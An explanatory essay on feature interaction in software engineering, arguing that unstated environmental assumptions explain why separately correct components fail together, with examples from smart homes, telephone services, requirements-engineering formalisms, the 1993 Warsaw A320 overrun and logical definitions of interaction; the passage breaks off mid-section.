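# Unstated environmental assumptions as the common cause of component interaction failures

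## Correct components that fail together

Software engineers use the term "feature interaction" when parts of a system that work separately change one another's behaviour once they run together. Harmful interactions are a problem for anyone who assembles a large system from separately built parts, because testing each part alone does not reveal them. *What's in a Feature?* (Classen, Heymans and Schobbens, 2008) describes a company that sells smart-home systems and lets each customer choose the functions. The security function telephones the police when a sensor detects movement. The temperature control function keeps a room within a range set by the owner, and can use a heater, an air conditioner or a ceiling fan to do so. If a customer buys both functions for the same room, the sensor detects the fan's blades when they start to turn, and the system telephones the police even though there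 is no burglar.

The sensor in that room detects movement, the telephone line works and the fan cools the air, so a technician inspecting any one of them would find no fault. Classen and colleagues found the conflict on paper. They took a smart-home product line with 16 features, wrote out a version with 11 of them as 30 logical formulae, and ran a program to check whether all the requirements still held when the features ran together. The program found two conflicts, the one with the fan and another between a feature for when the owner is away and a feature that controls energy use. They say that neither the example nor the tool is realistic, so the fan illustrates the problem well but is not evidence of how often it occurs.

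A component is a part of a system that someone builds and specifies separately from the rest. A feature is a component that adds a unit of functionality to something that already runs without it, as the alarm does to the smart home. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003), in *Feature interaction*, note that different developers usually add the features at different times, and usually test them in isolation. A specification is a statement of what a component does at its boundary with everything else. For the alarm it is roughly "call the police if the sensor detects movement". The requirement is what the owner wants to be true of the world, which here is that the police are told about burglars (and, if the owner has to pay for wasted visits, about nothing else). The environment of a component is everything relevant outside it, including the other components. For the alarm's designer, both the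 fan and the burglar are part of the environment.

Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999) defines feature interaction broadly, as any way in which features modify or influence another feature in determining the system's overall behavior. Most writers mean only unwanted interactions, where components meet their requirements separately but not together. The term has this narrower meaning unless an adjective indicates otherwise.

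### Features by the hundred

Telephone engineers named the problem "feature interaction". Zave recounts that computers began to control telephone switches in the 1960s, which let companies add functions such as call forwarding in software. According to *Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem* (Areces, Bouma and de Rijke, 1999), the phrase seems to date from 1983, when Bellcore, the research company of the American regional telephone operators, published a comprehensive set of feature descriptions. Classical telephone features eventually numbered in the hundreds.

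The way engineers described these features contributed a good deal to the trouble. They described each feature as a change to a basic telephone call, without taking account of any other feature. This approach was attractive because, as Bredereke explains in *On Feature Orientation and on Requirements Encapsulation Using Families of Requirements* (2004), a company could introduce a new feature, advertise it and price it separately without changing the large body of descriptions it already had. It was fairly easy to make a new feature work on its own, but customers could buy features in too many combinations for anyone to check that it worked in all of them.

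*Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examined eight common telephone features, including call waiting, three-way calling and the 911 emergency service. The specifications already listed at least one interaction for 20 of the 28 possible pairs, and 37 interactions in all. Not every interaction was a fault, but an engineer had to settle each one and a user might have to learn it. With 300 features there are 44,850 pairs, not counting groups of three.

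A standard example is a telephone case that Bredereke encountered as a customer. Bredereke had a Bell Canada calling card, which let the holder call from any phone and charge the call to their home account. Each call began with an authentication code. To avoid entering the code again, the holder could press "#" at the end of a call, instead of hanging up, and dial the next number immediately. Bredereke also had voice mail at work. To hear messages from elsewhere, a user called an access number, entered the mailbox number followed by "#", and then entered a passcode followed by "#".

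Each service is sensible, and each works. But a traveller who uses the card to call the mailbox gets stuck at the first "#". The voice-mail service requires the call to continue so that the passcode can follow, while the calling card service ends the call when the same key is pressed. Bell's remedy was to require card holders to press "#" for at least two seconds when they wanted a new call.

The remedy in effect gives the telephone a new signal, the long press. In *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (2002), Bredereke points out that this cannot go on for long, since an ordinary telephone has only twelve buttons, a hook switch and a few tones, and there are far more services than signals. Bredereke traces the problem to the definitions of several services, which implicitly assume exclusive access to the user's telephone. The definition of the calling card included no machine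 at the far end of the line, so nobody who worked on it had to consider how such a machine might interpret "#".

### Interactions that people want

Some interactions are good, and Zave says that their existence "cannot be overemphasized" because most of the literature assumes that all interactions are bad. In her main example, a subscriber has one feature that forwards a call when the line is busy and another that offers the caller voice mail, and the system lets only the feature with the higher priority act. If voice mail has the higher priority, the forwarding feature does nothing, although its description specifies that it should forward the call. The designers intended this. Without the priority rule, they would have to change the forwarding feature's condition from "the line is busy" to "the line is busy and voice mail is off", and make a similar change whenever anyone added another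 way of handling a busy line.

So a feature can depart from its description when combined with other features without leaving anyone worse off. This is a failure only if someone's requirement goes unmet, which is not always obvious. Zave imagines that Alice forwards her calls to Bob, while Bob forwards his to Carol. Whether a call for Alice should reach Carol depends on why the calls are being forwarded. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, it should, because Bob is at Carol's phone. If Bob is on holiday and Alice has borrowed his office, it should not, because Carol is Bob's secretary and doesn't handle Alice's calls. The forwarding settings are identical in both cases, and no telephone switch can observe the office arrangements that distinguish them.

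### One explanation in three strengths

The failures involving the fan and the "#" key both arose from unstated assumptions about the environment. Classen and colleagues use a framework that separates facts about the world from requirements and specifications. For the alarm, they list two such facts: burglars cause movement when they break in, and a sensor connected to the system monitors the house. Neither fact rules out other sources of movement, but concluding that there is a burglar because the sensor detected something requires ruling them out. Similarly, the calling card worked correctly only if "#" had no other use during a call, and the voice-mail service worked correctly only if every key the caller pressed reached the mailbox with no side effect on the way.

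Each of these is an unstated assumption, an unwritten premise about the environment that is needed to show that meeting the specification satisfies the requirement. The thesis is that such omissions explain why correct components fail together. Each specification was adequate only under a condition it omitted, and the other component violated that condition.

Calling unstated environmental assumptions a common cause means claiming that they explain many separate failures. Reliability engineers use the similar term "common-cause failure" to mean that one event disables several parts at once, as when a flood stops both a pump and its backup. In the smart home, no such event occurs and no part is disabled.

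System builders outside telephony have reached much the same diagnosis. In the mid-1990s, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom tried to assemble a system from existing parts. Although the parts were engineered for reuse and the team had the source code and knew the programming languages, the work took far longer than planned and the resulting system was slow, huge and brittle. Looking back in *Architectural Mismatch* (2009), they attribute virtually all their problems to incompatible assumptions built into the parts about their operating environment. This is strong testimony, but it comes from one project, and incompatible assumptions aren't always unstated. Two programs will still clash if both manuals specify that the program must control the main loop.

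Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) claim in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that wrong assumptions about the environment or other components are the usual reason engineers miss interactions they should have foreseen. This claim covers components in general. They add that engineers sometimes make such assumptions knowingly, because nobody can design a complex system without simplifying. Calder and colleagues say only that incorrect or ambiguous assumptions are often a source of interactions. Bredereke comes closest to the thesis, calling implicit, undocumented assumptions that new services can invalidate "one of the main causes" of the trouble, but does not claim that they are the main cause or the only one.

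These authors are evidently not all claiming the same thing, and it helps to separate three versions of the thesis.

The strong version of the claim is that every unwanted feature interaction comes from an unstated assumption. A single counterexample would refute it, such as a case where the designers wrote down every assumption and two components still could not both do their jobs. The obvious place to look for one is where two people want conflicting things.

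The moderate version is that unstated assumptions are the most frequent cause that builders could have prevented. Because this is a claim about frequency, examples cannot settle it. Testing it requires counts of real failures and a way to judge which omissions a careful engineer could have noticed beforehand without excessive effort or expense. None of the statements above goes quite this far, except perhaps the one by Garlan and colleagues about their own project.

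The weak version of the claim is only that every interaction failure can be described afterwards as the result of an unstated environmental assumption. Its flaw is that it is very hard to refute. After any failure, one can write "no other component does anything that stops this one from working", note that the specification omitted this assumption, and declare the failure explained. Adding that sentence in advance would have taught an engineer nothing about fans.

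Two WordPress plugins described by Kästner and colleagues show how far apart the weak and moderate versions can be. Each plugin rewrites a blog post before readers see it. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other replaces the characters ":]" with a smiling face. Because the weather tag ends in those two characters, the smiley plugin damages the tag if it runs first, and readers see mangled text. It is easy to say afterwards that the weather plugin needed to receive the post as the blogger wrote it. But if both developers had stated that assumption, nobody could use the two plugins together, since whichever ran second would receive a post that the other might have altered. If each developer had instead allowed for any alteration by other plugins, neither could have specified anything useful about how the output relates to what the blogger wrote. A narrower condition,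 that no earlier plugin changes the weather tag, would have helped, but a developer needs some idea of what other plugins might do to think of it.

Physical surroundings make it harder to specify components fully. Kästner and colleagues also consider a house with a heater, a ceiling fan and a controller that opens the windows, where the fan can push warm air from the heater out through an open window. A full specification of each device's effect on the room temperature might have to include the house's layout, its airflow and the behaviour of the other devices, and they think such a complete model is unrealistic in practice. They accept that one can usually blame an interaction on a specification that failed to anticipate it, but they think the problem is much bigger than that.

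The thesis also assumes that components have specifications, which may be incomplete, but machine-learned components often have none. Kästner and colleagues discuss an image-captioning system built from three learned models, which detect objects, compose sentences and rank the results. The system captioned a photograph of a teddy bear "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although the picture contained no computer. When researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, the caption got worse and included a person who was not in the picture. It is hard to identify which assumption failed, because no document defines a correct caption or what the detector must provide to the sentence model. The thesis applies more directly to proposals to prove an AI system safe relative to a world model, a formal description of how the world responds to the system's actions. If different people write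 the parts of such a model, each part can be correct on its own and still omit the equivalent of the fan.

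## How requirements, specifications and domain assumptions fit together

Anyone who claims that a specification omitted an assumption needs an account of which assumptions it depended on. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave one in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave recounts that they later worked with Carl Gunter and Elsa Gunter to condense it into *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000), which states the main conditions as logical formulas. Both papers start from the idea that requirements concern the world and not the computer; in requirements, Zave writes, "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

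Zave and Jackson use the word "machine" for the component that the engineers are building.

### Facts, wishes and the terms that express them

A sentence about the environment can state a fact or a wish. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls facts "indicative" and wishes "optative", after the grammatical moods. One of his examples, which appears in the University of Washington's *Optative vs. indicative moods*, is a formula meaning that everyone on an escalator is wearing a pair of shoes. If this is a fact, the escalator's designer can ignore bare feet, but if it is a wish, somebody has to stop barefoot passengers. The formula is the same in both cases, so engineers have to record separately whether they mean it as a fact or a wish.

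A requirement R is a wish, while a domain assumption W is a statement that the engineers take as fact. W describes how the environment behaves regardless of what the machine does, but Jackson adds that it must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running. For instance, a new traffic system changes how people drive, so W must describe their new habits. W is therefore partly a prediction and may turn out to be false.

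The terms in these statements also need a fixed meaning. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of controlling a zoo turnstile. A visitor inserts a coin and pushes the barrier partway, and the barrier then turns by itself and nudges the visitor into the zoo. Before writing any requirement, Jackson and Zave list five kinds of event (Push, Enter, Coin, Lock and Unlock) and write a designation for each, which is a description in ordinary English of how to recognise it. People can then check whether a formula is true by watching the turnstile.

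A designation can also hide a problem. Jackson and Zave designate Enter as the event in which a visitor pushes the barrier fully home and so gains entry. Climbing over the fence doesn't count as an Enter event, so the requirement that entries never exceed payments could formally hold on a day when half the visitors climbed in without paying. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach a similar example about a public park. They require that no one enter the park by any route without paying, so they have to add the facts that the fence is too tall to jump over and too deep to burrow under.

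### What the machine can detect and what it controls

A machine affects the world only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both the machine and the environment. At the turnstile, Push, Coin, Lock and Unlock are shared, but Enter is not, because it produces no electrical signal.

Visitors control Push and Coin, while the machine controls Lock and Unlock. Jackson and Zave hold that only one side ever controls an event, so they treat what looks like one kind of event as two if both the machine and the environment can start it.

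These distinctions limit what a specification S can contain. It may mention only shared phenomena, constrain only what the machine controls, and base its conditions only on what has already happened. "Entries never exceed payments" cannot be part of S because entries are not shared phenomena. The machine also cannot force anyone to insert a coin, but it can lock the barrier. That is sufficient because a visitor has to push before entering, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The machine can therefore count pushes and coins, and lock the barrier whenever the next push would be unpaid.

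Jackson and Zave assert the second fact only while the Lock and Unlock signals alternate. They don't know what the turnstile does if it receives two Lock signals in a row (it might ignore the second, or jam), so they assert nothing about that case.

### The central condition

The three kinds of statement come together in one condition:

S, W ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from S and W. If the machine behaves as S specifies and the environment behaves as W describes, the requirement is satisfied. Jackson writes E instead of W for the domain assumptions, and Godfrey and colleagues write D, but the condition is the same.

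Jackson's lift example shows how much meeting a requirement can depend on W. As the car rises towards a floor, a sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below it. After the motor switches off, the car rises another 8 inches. A machine that switches off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. The specification mentions only the sensor and the motor, so it takes the two measurements to work out where the car stops. If the car coasted for 14 inches, the machine would still meet its specification, but the car would stop 5.75 inches above the floor and passengers could trip.

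Jackson insists that the deduction must need "no further knowledge of the environment". This allows the work to be divided, since a programmer who has S does not have to know anything about lifts. It also provides a test for omissions, because W is incomplete if the argument works only when the reader adds something from general knowledge.

### The patient monitor

The 2000 paper uses a hospital monitor as its example. The requirement is that the monitor notifies a nurse if a patient's heart stops. Its sensor picks up sound from the patient's chest, and the monitor can set off a buzzer at the nurses' station. The paper sorts the phenomena into four classes, according to whether the environment or the system (meaning the machine) controls them and whether the other side can observe them.

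| Class | Controlled by | Visible to the other side | In the patient monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_h | environment | no | the heartbeat and the nurse |
| e_v | environment | yes | sounds from the patient's chest |
| s_v | system | yes | the buzzer |
| s_h | system | no | the stored data from the sensor |

R and W may mention anything in the first three classes. S may mention only e_v and s_v, the chest sounds and the buzzer. So the requirement is about a heart and a nurse, while the specification cannot mention either of them:

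- R: if the heart stops, a nurse is notified.
- S: if the chest sound stays below a set threshold for a set time, the buzzer sounds.

W needs two premises to connect the specification to the requirement. The first is that if the heart has stopped, the chest sound stays below the threshold for the set time. The second is that a nurse is always close enough to the station to hear the buzzer. When the heart stops, the chest sound stays below the threshold by the first premise, so the buzzer sounds by the specification, and a nurse hears it by the second premise. If the first premise were false, the heart could stop without the buzzer sounding, and if the second were false, the buzzer could sound with no nurse close enough to hear it.

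The two premises need different kinds of attention. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* uses "expectation" for an assumption that prescribes behaviour the machine cannot enforce, such as what people will do. The premise about the nurse is an expectation, and the hospital can help make it true by arranging shifts. The hospital cannot make a stopped heart quiet, so a doctor has to check whether that premise is true.

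### Why a valid proof is not enough

The 2000 paper breaks the central condition into formulas that a theorem prover can check. The first is adequacy:

∀e_h, e_v, s_v: (W ∧ S) ⇒ R

This restates the central condition that if W and S both hold, then so does R, whatever happens in the environment and at the interface.

Adequacy has a serious weakness, which is that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose one person writes in W that a nurse is always within earshot of the station, and another writes that the station and everything within earshot of it are empty at night. No possible ward fits both statements. W ∧ S is then never true, so the formula holds for every S, including the specification of a monitor that does nothing at all. To exclude this, the paper requires consistency of W:

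∃e_h, e_v, s_v: W

That is, there is at least one way for the world to be that makes all the domain assumptions true together.

Even this is not sufficient, because W can be consistent by itself and still contradict the machine. The paper shows this with a counterexample to an older scheme, David Parnas and Jan Madey's functional-documentation model, in which engineers write five relations. NAT states what nature permits and REQ states what the customer wants, both in terms of the monitored quantities m and the controlled quantities c. IN describes how the input devices turn m into the software's inputs i, SOF how the software turns i into outputs o, and OUT how the output devices turn o into c. The design is acceptable if REQ follows from the other four.

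In essence, the counterexample is this. For every time t:

- NAT: m(t) is negative and c(t) is positive.
- REQ: c(t+3) = −m(t).
- IN: i(t+1) = m(t).
- SOF: o(t+1) = i(t).
- OUT: c(t+1) = o(t).

The two devices and the program each pass their value on unchanged after one unit of time, so c(t+3) = m(t). If m is −5, the customer wants c to be 5 three units later, but the program produces −5 because the programmer left out a minus sign. The design still counts as acceptable. NAT makes c positive and the other three relations make it negative, so the four premises contradict one another, and any statement, including REQ, can be validly proved from them. NAT is consistent by itself, and the customer's requirement can be met, since a positive c equal to −m exists for every negative m.

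The remedy is a third condition, relative consistency:

∀e_v: (∃e_h, s_v: W) ⇒ [(∃s_v: S) ∧ ∀s_v: (S ⇒ ∃e_h: W)]

For every course of visible events that W allows, the specification S must permit the machine at least one response, and every response it permits must be compatible with W. In the counterexample, W allows m to stay at −5, but the design permits only a negative c, which W rules out. Requiring W and S to agree in just one situation would be too weak, because a machine could meet that condition and still contradict W in every other situation.

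These conditions detect contradictions but not falsehoods. A coherent W that describes a hospital in which nurses never leave the station will pass all three, even though real nurses do leave it. Godfrey and colleagues distinguish proving things about a model, which is mathematics, from proving that the model is correct, which requires observation.

### What counts as an unstated assumption

The framework makes an exact definition possible. Let W contain everything that anyone has written down about the environment, and suppose that R does not follow from S and W:

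S, W ⊬ R

Now let U be a set of further statements of fact about the environment, whose truth does not depend on whether this machine does its job. U closes the gap if it meets three conditions:

- S, W, U ⊢ R, so the requirement follows once U is added.
- W and U together pass both consistency conditions.
- Every statement in U is needed, so the deduction fails if any one of them is removed.

The members of U are unstated assumptions. If the engineers had written down only the premise about the chest sound, then "there is always a nurse close enough to hear the buzzer" would be in U.

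Most unstated assumptions are true and stay true. For example, nobody writes in W that air carries sound. Leaving an assumption out of W causes trouble only when the assumption stops being true.

Different assumptions can usually close the same gap. "A nurse is always at the station" would work as well as "a nurse is always within earshot", but it demands more of the hospital. The weakest assumption that closes the gap is the implication "if W and S hold, then R holds". Jackson points out that, unless it is a tautology, this implication is itself a further assertion about the environment. However, an engineer who wrote it down would still not know what else must be true of the hospital for the design to satisfy R.

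The weak version of the thesis, that every interaction failure can be described afterwards as the result of an unstated assumption, is close to a theorem, which is why it is so hard to refute. Suppose that a machine meets its specification S, every stated domain assumption in W is true, and the requirement R still fails. Then R did not follow from S and W, because true premises cannot imply a false conclusion. For the same reason, if adding a set of unstated assumptions U to S and W would make R follow, at least one statement in U must be false. No such U exists if R contradicts S and W.

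Two other kinds of mistake look similar from the outside. The first is an assumption that is stated but false. R still follows from S and W, but W describes the world incorrectly. Because the assumption is already written down, the remedy is to check it against the facts.

The other is a missing requirement, where the proof is valid, W is true and R is satisfied, but people are still harmed. Godfrey and colleagues give the example of a level crossing where the gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification is to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. The gate takes 10 seconds to come down, and trains travel at under 72 kilometres an hour, so they take longer than 10 seconds to cover the 200 metres and the requirement is met. Godfrey and colleagues then ask whether cars already on the tracks have time to leave. The requirement does not mention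 these cars, so one could be stuck between the gates when the train arrives even though every formula is satisfied.

The same incident can point to a missing requirement or an unstated assumption, depending on which requirements people wrote down. In the smart home, the false alarm from the fan points to a missing requirement if the owner asked only that the police be told about burglars. If the owner also asked for no false alarms, it points to an unstated assumption.

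### Reverse thrust and the landing at Warsaw

Jackson's best-known example of a false assumption concerns an aircraft that overran a runway. Godfrey and colleagues write it out in full. The requirement is that the pilot can engage reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. The aircraft's computer cannot observe that directly, but it receives pulses from sensors on the wheels. So the specification permits reverse thrust if and only if there are wheel pulses, and W contains two assumptions:

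- The aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- There are wheel pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.

The deduction is valid, since each "if and only if" leads to the next, but the first assumption can be false. On a wet runway, the tyres can ride on a film of water (aquaplaning), so the aircraft moves along the runway without its wheels turning. The computer then blocks reverse thrust just when the pilot needs it.

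Van Lamsweerde connects this example with a real accident, the landing of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives rather different facts. Reverse thrust on this aircraft depended on weight, not on the wheels turning. The shock absorbers of both main landing gears had to be compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift after landing, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots at both main gears.

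The right gear touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reverse thrust became available only then, because the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes began working about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment 90 metres further on. Two of the 70 people on board died.

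Aquaplaning therefore does not explain the delay in reverse thrust, which became available as soon as the left gear came down. Aquaplaning did make the braking less effective afterwards, and the commission thought it probably began early in the landing run. Jackson's wheel premise fits the wheel brakes better, since they depended on wheel rotation. Even for the brakes, the details are uncertain, because the commission gives the threshold as 72 knots in one place and as a fraction of a computed reference speed in another, and does not attribute the four-second delay to water.

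The assumption that failed at Warsaw was closer to "an aircraft that has landed soon puts its weight on both main gears". Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew added 20 knots to their approach speed as a precaution, which Lufthansa's manual allowed. Peter Ladkin, who transcribed the accident report, explains in his notes to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* that if the expected loss of airspeed does not come, the extra speed keeps the wings generating lift and the aircraft floats over the runway. The crew also banked to the right against a crosswind, so one wheel touched first. Both techniques are recognised, but together they kept weight off the left gear for nine seconds, and so the assumption failed.

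The Main Commission primarily blamed the crew's decisions, above all for continuing the landing with too much tailwind and speed when they could still have gone around for another attempt. It listed the design of the braking systems as a factor in the crew's actions, and recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

The commission also did not establish what Airbus's engineers had written down. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the accident "might have resulted" from the implicit use of the wheel premise, which would make it an unstated assumption, whereas the classroom version states it as a numbered line in W. The example is a good illustration of a valid proof with a false premise, but it is unreliable as a history of the accident.

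### One machine in one environment

The condition S, W ⊢ R contains only one specification, S, so it describes one machine in one environment. It does not cover what happens when someone installs another machine there.

Van Lamsweerde's main example is a car that releases its handbrake automatically. The controller cannot detect that the driver wants to leave, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. Starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so the handbrake could release when the driver has no intention of leaving. Van Lamsweerde concludes that the engineers should have included the air conditioning in their study of the environment, although it seems unrelated to handbrakes. They could easily have described it within the framework, but the framework does not help engineers notice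 that it is relevant.

Adding a machine can invalidate the earlier proof in more than one way. If the hospital connects a ventilator to the patient on the monitor, the ventilator may make enough noise in the chest to keep the sound above the threshold after the heart has stopped, making a previously true premise in W false. If the zoo adds a fire-safety controller that sends its own Unlock signals to the turnstile, the signals may no longer alternate, and Jackson and Zave deliberately asserted nothing about that case. Every statement in W then remains true, but W is no longer enough to prove that visitors pay.

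The natural extension is to give each feature its own R, W and S and check whether the proofs still hold when the features are combined. The hospital could not tell from the monitor's own proof that this check is needed, because that proof remains valid after the ventilator arrives, even though it describes a ward without one.

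## Feature interaction as a failed joint proof

Classen and colleagues extend Zave and Jackson's condition from one machine to a collection of features. They define a feature as a triple of requirements, domain assumptions and a specification:

f = (R, W, S)

A feature is consistent if its own proof shows that R follows from S and W. Classen and colleagues prescribe neither a language for the three parts nor a method of proof. Engineers may use a formal derivation, a series of tests or even an argument from the programmer's reputation, such as "Dijkstra programmed it", as long as they can justify the choice by the confidence they need.

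### Three conditions for an interaction

Separate proofs for every feature do not establish that the features work together. Under the definition, a set of two or more features f1, …, fn interacts if it meets three conditions:

- Each feature works alone: Si, Wi |∼ Ri for every i.
- The features do not all work together: S1, …, Sn, W1, …, Wn |≁ R1 ∧ … ∧ Rn.
- If engineers take away any one feature, the rest do work together.

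The symbol |∼ means "follows from", like ⊢, and |≁ means "does not follow from". Classen and colleagues use |∼ to allow for non-monotonic reasoning, in which adding a premise can remove a conclusion.

The last condition requires an interaction to be minimal, so that engineers don't count one fault many times. The paper's simplified smart home has five functions: heating, air conditioning, a ceiling fan, a burglar alarm and a police call. Customers can buy any combination, which makes 31 possible products, eight of which include both the fan and the police call. All eight would count as separate interactions without the minimality condition, even though functions such as air conditioning play no part in the fault. The condition leaves only the pair of fan and police call.

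Larger interactions are still possible. In the house where a fan pushes the heater's warm air out through an open window, the heater, the fan and the window controller form a three-way interaction if each pair works acceptably without the third.

Classen and colleagues then give an example that complicates their own definition. Two features, f1 and f2, each print a log on the same dot-matrix printer. Each works alone, but when both run, whichever gets the printer first locks the other out. A third feature, f3, is a piece of software that lets several programs use the printer at once. With all three installed, both logs get printed:

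- S1, S2, W1, W2 |≁ R1 ∧ R2
- S1, S2, S3, W1, W2, W3 |∼ R1 ∧ R2 ∧ R3

So adding a feature can remove an interaction as well as cause one. Classen and colleagues reply that this does not invalidate the definition, and that features that need each other are a different type of interaction, which they leave aside. They would normally record a harmful interaction in the product catalogue as a rule that two features exclude each other, and a dependency as a rule that one feature requires another.

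This reply does not fully resolve the printer example. Classen and colleagues count any subset of a system's features that meets the three conditions as an interaction in that system. The two loggers, f1 and f2, meet them, so a system with all three features contains an interaction even though it works correctly. A rule that f1 excludes f2 would also stop customers from buying that working system, so the engineer needs to record that the loggers clash unless f3 is present.

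Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *WIFI* (short for "What is a Feature Interaction?"), describe an interaction as a logical formula over features instead of a set, so the printer fault becomes f1 ∧ f2 ∧ ¬f3. One of their examples from real software is a Linux fault that occurs when either of two sound options is on and a third option, I2C, is off. *Feature causality* has the same aim but uses counterfactual reasoning to identify which features and feature interactions are responsible for an effect.

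The definition misses some bad combinations because every requirement holds. Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh (2008), in *Feature interaction: the security threat from within software systems*, describe one that the researcher Hall found in email. A university has a group address that forwards each message to all postgraduate students. One student goes on holiday and turns on an automatic reply, which goes to the group address. The group feature forwards the reply to every member, including the absent student, whose mailbox replies again, and the loop continues indefinitely. Both features do what their owners asked. Nhlabatsi and colleagues conclude that engineers should also check a pair of features against requirements that belong to neither, such as a limit on repeated messages.

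### Why ordinary logic rules the definition out

In ordinary (classical) logic, no set of features could ever meet the definition. A classical proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier lines. Extra premises leave every line of the list as valid as it was before, so they can add conclusions but never remove any. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Applied to two features, it gives the following argument:

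1. S1, W1 ⊢ R1, because the first feature works alone.
2. S2, W2 ⊢ R2, because the second feature works alone.
3. S1, W1, S2, W2 ⊢ R1, because the proof in step 1 is still a proof when more premises are available.
4. S1, W1, S2, W2 ⊢ R2, for the same reason.
5. S1, W1, S2, W2 ⊢ R1 ∧ R2, from steps 3 and 4.

Step 5 contradicts the condition that the joint proof fails. The argument works in the same way for any number of features.

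This observation comes from *Problem-Oriented Feature Interaction Detection in Software Product Lines* (Classen, 2007), a short paper that states the definition with the ordinary symbol ⊢. A footnote points out that no system can satisfy the definition in classical logic, and that it is of interest because other formalisms are not monotonic. The 2008 paper replaces ⊢ with |∼.

Classen does not ask how a real interaction would then show up in the formulas. The police do come to the house that has the fan, although the alarm and the fan each have a sound proof. It follows from the definition that the written descriptions could reveal this interaction in two ways.

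In one case, the premises of the two features cannot all be true together. The joint proof then succeeds trivially, like the proof for the hospital monitor that does nothing, and only a separate consistency check will find the fault.

The other possibility is that the alarm's proof was never a classical proof, because it relied on a silent default such as "nothing else moves in this room". This default stops applying once a premise introduces something else that moves. The fan's description includes such a premise, so the alarm's proof fails when the two descriptions are combined.

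This reasoning assumes that engineers combine features by asserting all their statements together, as the definition requires. Real systems often combine them differently. In Zave's telephone example, a priority rule prevents the forwarding feature from acting when voice mail is on, so the combined system no longer satisfies the forwarding specification as written. Step 3 then does not apply, because S1 is no longer a premise. Zave therefore argues that characterising inconsistency precisely requires knowing the language of the descriptions and the operation that combines them.

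### The fan and the alarm as a contradiction

Classen and colleagues word the alarm's requirement as "Notify the police of the presence of burglars", which permits false alarms. An interaction exists only if the requirement is that the system calls the police exactly when there is a burglar. The formal version in their software was presumably stronger than the English sentence, since the software reported a conflict.

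The example needs seven simple statements, each about the same room at the same moment while the alarm is on:

| Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | there is a burglar in the room |
| M | something is moving in the room |
| D | the sensor detects movement |
| P | the system calls the police |
| H | the room is too hot |
| F | the fan is turning |
| C | the room is getting cooler |

With → for "if … then" and ↔ for "exactly when", the two features are:

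| | Police call | Temperature control |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | R1: P ↔ B | R2: H → C |
| Specification | S1: P ↔ D | S2: H → F |
| Domain assumptions | W1: D ↔ M, B → M, M → B | W2: F → C, F → M |

The first two assumptions in W1 correspond roughly to the two facts that Classen and colleagues list for the alarm. They leave out the third, M → B, which means that nothing but a burglar moves in the room. R1 follows only when this assumption is included, since P, D, M and B are then all true or all false together. The proof of R2 is shorter. If the room is too hot, the fan turns, and if the fan turns, the room gets cooler.

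When engineers combine the two columns, both requirements still follow by monotonicity. But the combined premises also imply H → B, meaning that every overheated room contains a burglar. If the room is too hot, the fan turns; if the fan turns, something is moving; and if something is moving, there is a burglar.

This is absurd but not contradictory, because on a cool day with no burglar all seven statements are false and every premise is true. A program that only checks whether the premises can all hold at once will find that day and report no problem. The contradiction appears only when an engineer adds H and ¬B, a hot day with no burglar. The alarm's premises allow such a day, with nothing moving and no call, and so do the temperature control's, with the fan turning. But the two sets of premises combined with H and ¬B imply both B and ¬B.

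So a consistency check has to cover the situations that can arise. Areces and colleagues, who define interaction as a contradiction of this kind, build such situations into their description of a telephone network. Under their rules, an idle user can lift the receiver, and a user with a dial tone can dial a number. In their example, subscriber C blocks calls from A, and B forwards all calls to C. The blocking feature includes a statement that A's phone is never calling C's, but forwarding makes A's phone call C's whenever A dials B. Since the rules guarantee that A can dial B, the contradiction follows mechanically, without anyone having to think of that call.

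Areces and colleagues also found that they could not simply add call blocking to the basic telephone service. The basic service connects anyone who dials an idle phone, so a statement that some callers never get through contradicts it. They had to delete the basic rule and write two new ones, one for blocked callers and one for everybody else. They remark that a new feature always modifies, and hence contradicts, a basic system that engineers have described completely. Deleting a rule can remove conclusions even though the logic is classical.

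Consistency checks are a common way to look for interactions. Calder and colleagues found that researchers who describe features purely by their logical properties usually define interaction as inconsistency or unsatisfiability. For instance, in *Feature specification and automated conflict detection* (2003), two features conflict essentially if their specifications are inconsistent given axioms about the underlying system.

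A contradiction also requires a shared vocabulary. By Craig's interpolation theorem, two consistent sets of statements can contradict each other only if one proves, and the other refutes, some statement that uses only terms they share. For the fan and the alarm, that statement is M. On a hot day with no burglar, the alarm's premises imply that nothing is moving, while the temperature control's premises imply that something is. If one team had written about "intruder motion" and the other about "blade rotation", with nothing to connect the two terms, no consistency check could have found the conflict.

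### The same failure as a silent default

Now suppose that nobody writes M → B, but everyone who reads the descriptions follows the convention that something moves in the room only if the descriptions give a cause for it. When the police call is the only feature, the only cause in the descriptions is a burglar, so the convention implies M → B, and R1 follows as before.

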